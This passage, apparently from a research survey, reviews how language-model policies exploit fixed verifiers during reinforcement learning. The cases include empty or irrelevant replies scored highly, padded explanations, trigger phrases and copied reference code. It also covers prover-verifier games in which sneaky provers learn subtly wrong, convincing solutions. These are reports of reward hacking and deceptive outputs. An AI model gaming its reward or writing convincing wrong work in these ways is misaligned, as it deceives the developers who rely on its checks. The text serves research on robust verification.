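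Even a direct count of exploits before training can be a poor predictor of how quickly cheating spreads during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems that a policy could pass by cheating, for instance by writing its own tests. A policy that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer than one that cheated less before half its answers were cheats. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem all changed how long this took.

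### Were the problems simply too hard?

The policy in *Reward Under Attack* had very little chance of earning its reward by solving problems correctly. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on easier problems, with a reward for matching the true answer. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts, rose from 0.1% to only 4.2%. Accuracy below 4% is therefore about what one would expect from this policy even with a perfect verifier, so it adds little to the evidence of exploitation, which comes from the high scores for wrong solutions.

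Exploitation could plausibly get worse when few honest answers earn reward. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers, one of which is an exploit with a reward of 1. If the other seven earn 0, the exploit's advantage is 2.65. If four of the others are correct and also earn 1, its advantage falls to 0.77, so GRPO still reinforces the exploit, but less than a third as strongly.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors, reports this pattern. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve, which the paper attributes to copies probably being the only answers that earned any reward. Switching to a 32-billion-parameter model helped, but some cheating continued. Deng and colleagues found that ordering problems from easy to hard led to earlier exploitation than many other orderings did. They suggest that correct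 answers become rare once the problems get hard, and so compete less with the exploits.

The analysis by Li and colleagues gives a rough condition for this. Training tends to favour a wrong answer over the right one when u > V, where V is the share of all the policy's answers that the verifier accepts, and u is roughly how often the verifier accepts that wrong answer when the policy gives it. A weak policy has a low V, so even exploits that work on few problems can spread. But an exploit that works on every problem has u = 1, which exceeds V until the verifier accepts everything. By this reasoning, training would still have pushed a much stronger policy towards Qwen's opening line. The condition leaves out other effects of similar size, so it can only suggest a direction.

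Harder problems can also reduce exploitation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), trained models cheated less on hard programming problems than on easier ones, apparently because cheating was harder on them. These results come from tests after training, so they don't show what the models would have learned by practising on the hard problems.

The better evidence comes from policies that could already solve many of their training problems. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) built a process reward model that slightly beat the previous best result on ProcessBench. They used it to train three policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 medium and hard school-competition problems. Before training, the two policies specialised in mathematics scored 61% and 72% on a standard test from the same source as those problems, so they could often earn reward by solving problems correctly.

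Every run that relied on the process reward model alone still ended in exploitation. In the run Cheng and colleagues describe most fully, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy first improved from 39.5% to 49.3% on average across five benchmarks, then collapsed around step 270, a rise and fall typical of overoptimisation. The policy had learned to write nothing, or to give irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday." They attribute this to the verifier scoring each step only from the text up to that point, which means it cannot detect that no solution will follow.

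They suggest that a verifier that writes out its assessment might notice this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives some reason for doubt, at least for checkers of final answers. In that paper, verifiers that only output a score were much more robust than those that generate text, both in fixed tests and in training, so the fixed tests correctly predicted which kind would be more robust in training.

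*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reused this training set-up and comes closest to testing the scarcity explanation directly. With a verifier trained on human step labels, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy collapsed in under 50 iterations, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one lasted several hundred. If a shortage of honest reward were the main cause, the weaker policy should have collapsed first. Scarcity may still have an effect, since the larger policy may just be quicker at finding exploits, but it clearly isn't necessary for collapse.

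Basing some of the reward on true answers has had mixed results. When Cheng and colleagues did this for 10% of the problems, training stayed stable and final accuracy was higher, at 53.3%. Gadetsky and colleagues did the same with their human-labelled verifier, but all three of their policies still exploited the verifier. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy did so earlier than it had without the true answers.

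Their second verifier had the same architecture and learned from the same solutions, but it was trained to agree with a language model's own estimates of where each solution first went wrong instead of with human labels. It was practically equal to the labelled verifier at picking the best of eight solutions, with average accuracies of 60.1% and 60.0%. The two behaved very differently in training. Both mathematics policies completed all 532 iterations against the unlabelled verifier without any sign of exploitation.

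A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy did exploit the unlabelled verifier, but only at around iteration 100, whereas it exploited the labelled one at around iteration 30. It wrote empty or nonsensical replies to exploit the labelled verifier, but with the unlabelled one it wrote a single correct step and stopped. For example, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it set up the two possible equations, solved neither, and received a score of 0.99.

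To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third verifier by the ordinary supervised method, using labels from the unlabelled verifier instead of human labels. The policy stopped giving empty replies and instead packed its whole solution into one long step. This suggests that the exploit it found depended more on the pattern of labels than on the training method.

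## Fixed verifiers that were not exploited

Some fixed verifiers are not exploited during training. Two mathematics policies did not exploit the verifier that Gadetsky and colleagues trained without human labels, and Arunkumar and colleagues found other such verifiers in a setting where they could compute every answer's true score exactly. Most of the verifiers below are hand-written checks, unit tests or prompted language models, so they never learned from a pool of flawed solutions. They still help explain how a fixed verifier can avoid being exploited, because nobody updated them during training.

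### A task with an exact true score

The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control program, which allows or blocks the actions of software agents. The program checks ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data include credentials, and applies the first matching rule in a list. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter language model, reads the request, the rules and the decision, then writes a few sentences explaining which features led to that decision.

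There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision whatever the other features are, and minimal if no feature can be dropped. A program checks all 1,024 subsets of the ten features and lists every minimal sufficient set. The true score of an explanation is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

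where P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal set, and R is the largest share of any one minimal set that the explanation covers. Explanations lose points for running too long or naming the wrong decision. An explanation that covers a whole minimal set but cites eight features, only three of them relevant, has P = 0.375 and R = 1, for a score of 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this scorer in seven ways and trained the same starting policy against each version for 150 steps. The exact scorer recorded true scores throughout but did not affect the reward. The researchers call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average and pessimistic if too low.

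| Verifier | Average error | Selection error | Final true score | Final verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| One access rule missing | −0.083 | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 |
| Language model finds the cited features | −0.067 | 0.090 | 0.865 | 1.000 |
| Similar features lumped together | +0.020 | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.961, 0.975 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | +0.185 | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |
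| Scores R alone | +0.052 | 0.193 | 0.692 | 1.000 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | −0.060 | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
| Checks only the decision | +0.163 | 0.453 | 0.714 | 1.000 |

When a cell has two figures, they come from two training runs. The true scores are for 96 explanations of decisions by programs held out of training, and the starting policy scored 0.731 on these. The final verifier scores are for training answers, so the last two columns describe different explanations.

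### The "stale policy" verifier

The verifier with a missing rule is the clearest example of a fixed verifier that was not exploited. Arunkumar and colleagues call this condition "stale policy", where "policy" means the list of access rules, not a language model. The verifier's copy of the list lacks one rule, as could happen if someone added a rule and forgot to update the verifier. In one access program, deleting a rule changed 2% to 10% of all decisions, depending on the rule.

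The policy still improved about as much as it did with the exact verifier. By the end of the two runs, the proxy verifier's score for the training answers was 0.31 and 0.38 below their true score. This is the opposite of overoptimisation, because the proxy understated the true score while the policy improved.

The reason is that this kind of training compares answers to the same question. Suppose four explanations have true scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the verifier takes 0.3 off each. Their average also falls by 0.3, so every advantage stays the same. A missing rule probably has a similar effect, because if the verifier has the wrong decision for a request, it marks down all the explanations that name the right one. A change in the order of the explanations would mislead the policy, but this verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher only 6.6% of the time.

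The policy did not exploit the language-model judge either, for the same reason, although the team had informally expected it to. At the start of training, the judge overrated the policy's answers, giving them 0.884 on average when their true score was 0.731. But it rarely ranked a worse answer above a better one, and the true score rose to 0.865 by the end of training. The team ran this condition only once.

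### Optimism that a policy can reach

The policy did exploit the two verifiers that overlook unnecessary features. It learned to pad its explanations, citing seven to nine features by the end instead of five or six. Its true score fell while the score the verifier gave it approached 1. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and received a perfect score from the verifier.

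Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a verifier's optimism does harm when it favours behaviour the policy can reach. Padding was easy to reach because the starting policy already cited about half of the ten features. Some sampled explanations would have cited more features than others, and the verifier rewarded the longer lists. The verifier that checks only the decision was also optimistic, but every explanation already named the right decision and earned full marks. The policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and its true score drifted down slightly.

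Pessimism alone doesn't protect a policy, since the true score also fell under the pessimistic verifier that randomly misread features. The team estimates that optimistic errors do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking, but only after multiplying selection error by the share of steps that had a learning signal. Without that adjustment, the most comparable pair of verifiers look almost equally harmful. The verifier that ignored unnecessary features had a selection error of 0.209 and lowered the true score by 0.204 and 0.232 points relative to the exact verifier. The one that randomly misread features had a selection error of 0.192 and lowered it by 0.193 and 0.223. In practice, a developer could tell from the noisy verifier's low scores that something was wrong, but not from near-perfect scores.

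A second implementation reproduced the pattern but not the size of the loss. In ten new runs, ignoring unnecessary features lowered the true score by between 0.017 and 0.096 points, and the missing rule was again harmless. With one model, the loss was close to zero until the team gave it a stronger starting point, which raised the loss to 0.087. They take this as a sign that a policy must be competent enough for an exploit to do harm. But the weaker version also learned to pad, so it may have had less true score to lose.

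### Loopholes that policies didn't learn

Egashira and colleagues tested reachability more directly, using the loopholes they planted in an arithmetic checker. Accepting any answer that contained the word "python" had ruined one model's accuracy, but it did not harm another model that had already learned to follow instructions. The second model never wrote the word during training, so it never triggered the flaw.

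They also trained models against checkers that accepted particular three-word phrases. Four of these cases show how the outcome depends on a phrase's initial frequency and its conditional advantage, which is positive if answers containing the phrase tend to be better than average.

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
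| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage, but one was about twice as common at the start. With "reason step by", the policy learned to repeat its instructions over and over. With "let me verify", it did the sums correctly and left the phrase out. Rarity isn't always enough, though. The last phrase was the least common of the four, but it often appeared in correct work, so it spread as the policy improved, and accuracy stalled.

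Some loopholes are hard to exploit even when a policy finds them. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was merely slower. The policy exploited the loophole more when the range was wide or close to 300 tokens, about the length its answers reached with a clean checker.

A loophole that works only some of the time is also less dangerous. When the "python" loophole worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and one model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies did not exploit it at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that measure uses true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the loophole works. A simpler explanation is that a correct answer always earned full reward. If a policy gets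 only one sum in five right, a loophole that works half the time earns more than trying to answer correctly, but it soon earns less as the policy improves.

### Errors confined to one problem

Planted loopholes may differ from the flaws in verifiers that developers actually use. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied naturally occurring flaws in the tests for MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, which a wrong program can sometimes pass. An extended version has about 105 per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the tasks for 400 steps, with rewards from either the original or the extended tests, and repeated each condition five times. Zhang chose the main comparisons in advance.

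The original tests were too lenient, giving 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the extra tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed, going from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It didn't grow when training continued to 800 steps, and in two other model families it stayed flat or declined over 400 steps. On new tasks, the policy trained with the extra tests scored just 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75.

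Zhang audited these apparent false positives and found that about half were wrong programs. The rest came from technicalities or faults in the extra tests.

The wrong programs probably failed to spread because each one exploited a gap in the tests for a particular task, and a program that passes three weak tests on one task is of little use on the next. The opening line, by contrast, earned full marks from a process reward model on every problem. Zhang also found that the models already made most of the characteristic mistakes before training. The 55 confirmed wrong programs with the most persistent mistake were all different, so the policy had not converged on a single trick.

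Training still sometimes reinforced wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to those programs. That share didn't grow during training, but a larger model might find a more general trick, and Zhang limits the claims to small models and short runs. The policy trained on the original tests also finished 1.60 points behind on new tasks whose original tests were lenient. This hints at harm, but five tasks accounted for most of the difference, and it did not clearly recur in the other two model families.

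### When accepted errors grow

If a correct program and a wrong one earn the same reward, it might seem that training would leave the balance between them alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that it often doesn't. They study a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the policy's answer is accepted and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then p(1 − q), and its rate of change is

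(1 − q) × (growth rate of p) − p × (growth rate of q).

Training always raises p in their model. Correctness falls if q grows fast enough for the second term to exceed the first.

In the simplest example, a problem has one correct answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. The policy has a separate adjustable weight for each. If the first two have probabilities g and h, a training step raises their weights in proportion to g(1 − p) and h(1 − p), so the log of the ratio h/g changes at the rate

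(1 − p)(h − g).

When a verifier accepts both the correct answer and an error, training widens the lead of whichever is already more common. If 20% of initial answers are correct and 5% contain the accepted error, training favours the correct answer, even though the verifier gives both the same score. A fixed verifier can therefore go unexploited just because correct answers were more common at the start.

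In a real network the same parameters affect every answer, which complicates this. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most quickly increase the log probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it grows as accepted errors become more common. The first term can be positive or negative. It is negative when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour correct answers over accepted errors, which can limit those errors.

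Moya and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. At the start of training, the first term was −1 and the second was 4q, so accepted errors should initially become more common only if they make up more than 25% of accepted answers. With a starting share of 10%, reward and correctness rose together. With 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout. But changing only the features of the rejected answers could make the decline start earlier or remove it, so no single share is safe in all cases.

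They also trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The model started with a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The theory only roughly fits the experiments on reachability. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start, when about 20% were correct, so judging by the three-answer example, it should have lost. It may have won because the same phrase works on every problem, while each problem has its own correct answer. The theory also assumes exact gradients and a verifier that never rejects correct answers, and its condition for growth applies only at one moment in training.

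Researchers can keep the verifier fixed and correct the policy instead. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted each training update to make the errors they found less likely. They designed the adjustment to leave the growth in verifier reward roughly unchanged. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without the adjustment. The method still needs new labels for the current policy's answers, and collecting such labels is also most of the work of refreshing a pool.

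### A strong judge and a weak one

Both judges were fixed in the rubric-based experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, but the stronger one was exploited much less. The judges differed on science questions as they had on medical ones. The share of wrongly credited criteria in science rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed at 19–28% under the strong one. Stronger verifiers also did better in the prover-verifier games, where large verifiers resisted sneaky provers.

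The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

The strong and weak judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes, such as crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. The strong judge made them less often, perhaps too rarely for the policy to learn to cause them. Although the rate stayed flat, roughly a fifth of the new credits in each period were still wrong. Each result comes from a single training run.

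A reliable judge also did not guarantee better answers. When the three trusted models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose those of the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little of it penalised errors. The judge mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

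Developers without a better standard may struggle to tell whether a policy is exploiting their verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't show this, even if it includes every answer, verdict and parameter, because the record would be the same whichever of the accepted answers were wrong. There can still be useful warning signs, though not a guarantee. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probabilities their policy gave to its answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference closely tracked the trusted models' scores in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and showed roughly when to stop training against the weak judge.

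### How general the pattern is

Gupta and Joshi also find that, across the studies they survey, the harm from a verifier error depends mainly on whether a policy can learn to trigger it. Errors tied to particular questions do limited or gradual damage, as in Zhang's experiment, but it can still add up. In one study, replacing reference answers with a model's own wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

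The survey also gives reasons for caution about results from short training runs. In one study that planted eight biases in a judge, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. Arunkumar and colleagues trained for 150 steps, which could be too few for a policy to find a slower exploit.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Most tasks were mathematical, several central results rest on a single run, and no study trained policies on long agentic tasks.

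There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it, and this may only become clear after training. Conditional advantage doesn't fully solve the problem, because computing it requires true rewards. Zhang's audit is more practical. It compares the two sets of tests on 16 answers per task from the untrained model. Its results correlated at 0.80 with where false positives later earned reward. The audit predicts where a policy will encounter a verifier's errors, but not whether the policy will learn to exploit them.

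The survey's most direct evidence for training a verifier on fixed data is a judge that developers trained once to resist misleading text, using a fixed but varied pool of examples. Training with this judge did not collapse, even though a new search still found errors in its judgments. A policy in ordinary training may never find those errors, but a stronger policy or a longer run might.

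## Retraining the verifier on each round's sneaky prover

A developer can train another model to search for a verifier's remaining errors, rather than wait for a policy to find them by chance. The developer then adds what the model finds to the verifier's training data and repeats the process. Research on this approach borrows from interactive proofs, a topic in the theory of computation. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker but trusted verifier that a statement is true. A good protocol lets the verifier use the prover's power without accepting false statements.

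In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used neural networks for both the prover and the verifier and had them learn the protocol by playing against each other.

### The game and the order of play

The 2021 game uses yes-or-no questions. The verifier receives a question and the prover's message, then gives a probability that the answer is yes. Its loss is −log of the probability it gives to the true answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the true answer is. The two therefore cooperate when the answer is yes and compete when it is no. The aim is a verifier that some prover can convince of every true "yes" and that no prover can convince of a false one.

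Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first, and "yes" and "no" are equally common as correct answers. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier will learn to answer "no" whenever "no" is correct, which gives the prover an infinite loss. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is log 2. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, an outcome Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

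If the verifier commits first, the prover can look for the messages that most persuade that particular verifier, so the verifier needs a rule that remains reliable against them. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the best strategy given that the follower will respond as well as it can. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier leads, the game is in such an equilibrium exactly when the verifier has both desired properties. The question must arrive after the verifier commits, because otherwise the verifier could commit to the right answer and ignore the prover.

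When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a good protocol is still an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message. Anil and colleagues trained the two networks with alternating updates and aimed for an equilibrium of this simultaneous game, because calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation.

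### Attacks on frozen toy verifiers

They tried the game on two small tasks. In one, the prover sees a bit and sends one of 16 tokens. It can't send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1. Token 1 therefore proves that the bit is 1, while the 14 tokens available in both cases prove nothing. In the other task, called FindThePlus, a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue cells contains one plus sign, and the prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can view only parts of the grid and relies on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when the plus was blue. When the plus was red, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

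High accuracy during training would not have shown that the verifier was robust, because it might have been recognising an accidental "tell" in the prover's messages. So the team froze each verifier and attacked it, both by continuing to train the prover against it and by optimising messages directly to raise its score. For comparison, they also attacked verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover, whose goal was always the correct answer.

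Every verifier still accepted all the true claims. Those trained in the game also rejected essentially all the false ones. Their lowest specificity, the share of false claims rejected, was 0.99, under direct message optimisation on FindThePlus. The cooperatively trained verifiers had a specificity of zero in every test, meaning they accepted every false claim. The paper's text calls these scores specificity, but its tables label them "precision", the share of accepted claims that are true. That label cannot be right, because a verifier that accepts all the true claims cannot have zero precision.

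This result is weaker evidence for adversarial training than it appears from the scores. The team stopped training on the token task once the verifier was perfect. For FindThePlus, they reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs, and said that performance fluctuated throughout training. So the game can produce a robust verifier, but perhaps not reliably. The baseline is also easy to beat, because its verifier trained with a cooperative prover that never tries to deceive it, whereas a verifier trained on a fixed pool would at least have seen some flawed solutions.

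### Soundness for worked solutions

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models and grade-school word problems. The prover writes a complete solution z to a problem x, and the verifier gives it a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. One language model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and a prompt assigns its role. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover's solutions checkable when two properties hold.

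- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier scores it 1.
- Soundness: whenever any prover from the same model family gives an incorrect solution, the verifier scores it 0.

In the idealised version of the game, the verifier minimises its classification loss on an equal mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions. A prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the score v and on q, which is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. A correct solution fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The reward must satisfy two conditions:

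r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂, and

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

In other words, fitting the role always pays more than not fitting it, and among solutions that fit, a higher score pays more.

If a prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, then by their Theorem 1, a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

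Completeness and soundness give an equilibrium because no player can gain by changing its strategy. The helpful prover already earns the highest possible reward, r(1, 1). The sneaky prover earns r(0, 1) and can't do better, because every incorrect solution scores 0 and no correct one fits its role. The verifier makes no mistakes, so its loss is already zero.

For the converse, the proof starts from an equilibrium and takes the verifier's loss to be zero. Suppose the verifier scored some incorrect solution to one problem above 0. The sneaky prover could raise its reward by switching to that solution on that problem alone, unless it was already using an incorrect solution that scored at least as high. Either way, its best response would include an incorrect solution with a score above 0, so the verifier's loss would be positive, which contradicts the assumption of zero loss. Completeness follows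 similarly. If the helpful prover were wrong on some problem, it would gain by switching to a correct solution, because a verifier with zero loss must score that solution 1.

Real models break several of these assumptions. The proof lets a prover change its solution to one problem without affecting the others, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Language models also sample their solutions randomly, and they can't represent every function. The proof needs a verifier with zero loss, which a small model may not reach. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and they aim for an approximate local one.

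### Why a fixed pool tests only one prover

The theorem also shows what a fixed pool leaves out. Take the verifier's error against a prover s to be the average score it gives to that prover's incorrect solutions, counting correct ones as zero:

E(s) = average over x of v(x, s(x)) × 1[s(x) is incorrect].

Soundness requires E(s) to be zero for every prover s in the class. A pool collected from a base model s₀ measures only E(s₀). The verifier can have no error on solutions from s₀ and still accept any number of incorrect solutions that s₀ never writes. The guarantee that Balcan and colleagues prove for "simple" verifiers has the same limit.

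In the terms of the 2021 game, the pool's provers move before the verifier, which is then trained on their mistakes, but the policy later trained against the verifier moves after it. Training a sneaky prover against the current verifier estimates the maximum of E(s). If the estimate is wrong, it is too low, because the attack missed the worst prover. Attack tests can therefore show that a verifier is unsound but can't prove that it is sound.

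### How a round works

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover.

1. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to the GSM8K word problems and split the training set in half, so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem.
2. For the verifier's half, they sampled solutions from the base prover and, after round 0, from the provers of earlier rounds. Each source supplied equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
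3. They trained a verifier on these solutions, starting from its original weights.
4. They froze the verifier and trained a prover against it with reinforcement learning, also from its original weights, choosing the helpful or sneaky role at random. In the main run, they stopped once the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
5. They added the new prover's solutions to the mixture and began the next round.

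The verifier learns from comparisons. For a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem, it minimises

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)),

where V is now an unbounded score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A small penalty on V² keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, adding the same constant to every score on a problem would leave the loss unchanged.

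The prover's main reward is Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC). The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and V′ is a solution's score minus the batch average. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 whether or not the solution fits.

Suppose a sneaky prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives V′ values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is incorrect, their rewards are −1.5 and 0.5. The other two get −1 each. The prover learns to write more solutions like the second, which is wrong but more convincing than average.

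This reward does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. In the helpful role, an incorrect solution with a V′ of 0.5 would earn −0.5, while a correct solution with a below-average score would earn −1. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness ahead of fitting the role because this worked better in practice than the other rewards they tried.

### What changes between rounds

In every round, the verifier trains on the same number of solutions per problem and for the same amount of time. Later solutions replace some of the earlier ones, and no weights carry over between rounds, so a verifier from round 0 and one from round 4 differ only in their data mixture.

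This makes the experiment unusually useful for comparing fixed and adaptive training. In round 0, every solution comes from the base prover, which has never trained against a verifier, so the pool is a level 0 pool much like the one in the 2021 recipe. From round 1 on, the pool also includes solutions from provers trained against earlier verifiers. If later verifiers are harder to exploit, extra data and longer training can't explain the improvement.

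A difference in content could still explain the benefit. The new solutions also differ from the old ones in difficulty and style, and the experiment has no control in which a frozen model writes equally subtle mistakes. A strong frozen model was enough to improve the verifier in Mohsin and colleagues' coding experiment, so prompting GPT-4 to write a pool of mistakes might have provided some of the same benefit here.

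Each verifier starts from its original weights, so everything it gains from earlier rounds comes from the stored solutions. The final verifier is therefore also trained on a fixed set of solutions, and a developer with the round 4 data could train an equivalent one without running the game. The adversary only has to adapt while the team collects the data. The resulting set differs from the usual level 1 pool mainly in how many times the search was repeated, with a new verifier each time.

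### How long the verifiers resisted attack

With each round of the main run, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to write highly convincing wrong solutions. This could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover. To rule that out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against the frozen verifiers from five rounds, with three different rewards.

One attacker received the SRC reward in the sneaky role. Another received the verifier's score for an incorrect solution and a fixed penalty for a correct one. These two attacks succeeded when 95% of the attacker's solutions were incorrect and scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The third attacker had no role and only maximised the verifier's score, and its attack succeeded when its accuracy fell below 20%.

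Verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size did best. After round 0, none of the three attackers found an exploit in them within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until round 4, both by the attacker with the SRC reward and by the one that simply maximised the score. In general, attackers took longer to exploit verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit.

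The attacker that maximised the score provides the most relevant evidence on fixed pools, because it is an ordinary policy training against a frozen verifier. Its success criterion, accuracy below 20%, is also the clearest, because it means the same thing in every round. The other two attacks must match the current helpful prover's scores, so they become harder if the verifier scores helpful solutions more highly, even if its scores for wrong solutions stay the same.

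The team chose the share of solutions from each earlier round by checking whether robustness increased over rounds, using verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size. Some of the improvement at that size may therefore reflect this tuning. They reused the same share for the larger verifiers without tuning it again, so the result at a hundredth of the prover's size, which is also stronger, is better evidence.

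Neither result rules out remaining exploits in the verifiers, since a longer attack might have succeeded. The 2021 attacks on toy verifiers were also a harder test, because they optimised the messages directly. Kirchner and colleagues say that their tests are far from complete and that there is no simple way to check a verifier against every sneaky prover in a model family.

The team also tested best-of-n selection. Later provers solve more problems, so an ordinary test would have made later verifiers look better regardless of their skill. They instead gave each verifier n/2 correct and n/2 incorrect solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so random selection would be right half the time. Accuracy rose over the rounds, but the solutions changed along with the verifier, and later ones may simply have been easier to judge. The rise fits the team's aim of making solutions easy to check,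 but it is weaker evidence of improvement in the verifier itself than the attack results are.

### Subtler flaws and human judges

The mistakes that fooled the verifiers became harder to spot. Early sneaky solutions could be nonsense. One, about a lemonade stand, discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculates about the seller's relatives. By round 3, a sneaky solution to a painting problem was almost entirely sound. In the problem, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, each gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the cost. The solution adds up the area correctly, then gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounds up to four gallons instead of three and calculates each flatmate's share as $100 instead of $75.

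GPT-4's ratings of small parts of the solutions showed the same trend. The average rating of the sneaky solutions rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The flaws became more concentrated, but GPT-4 could still find them.

Tests with people can show whether this is just a quirk of small verifiers. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made 15,983 judgements in total. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the untrained prover, which solved far fewer problems. A prover trained only for correct answers solved even more problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost by keeping solutions readable.

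Contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds, but this result comes from a smaller pilot study that the team describes as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have exaggerated the decline or practice could have hidden some of it, and the study can't separate the two effects. The examples and GPT-4's ratings are better evidence that the flaws became subtler.

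### What the tests leave out

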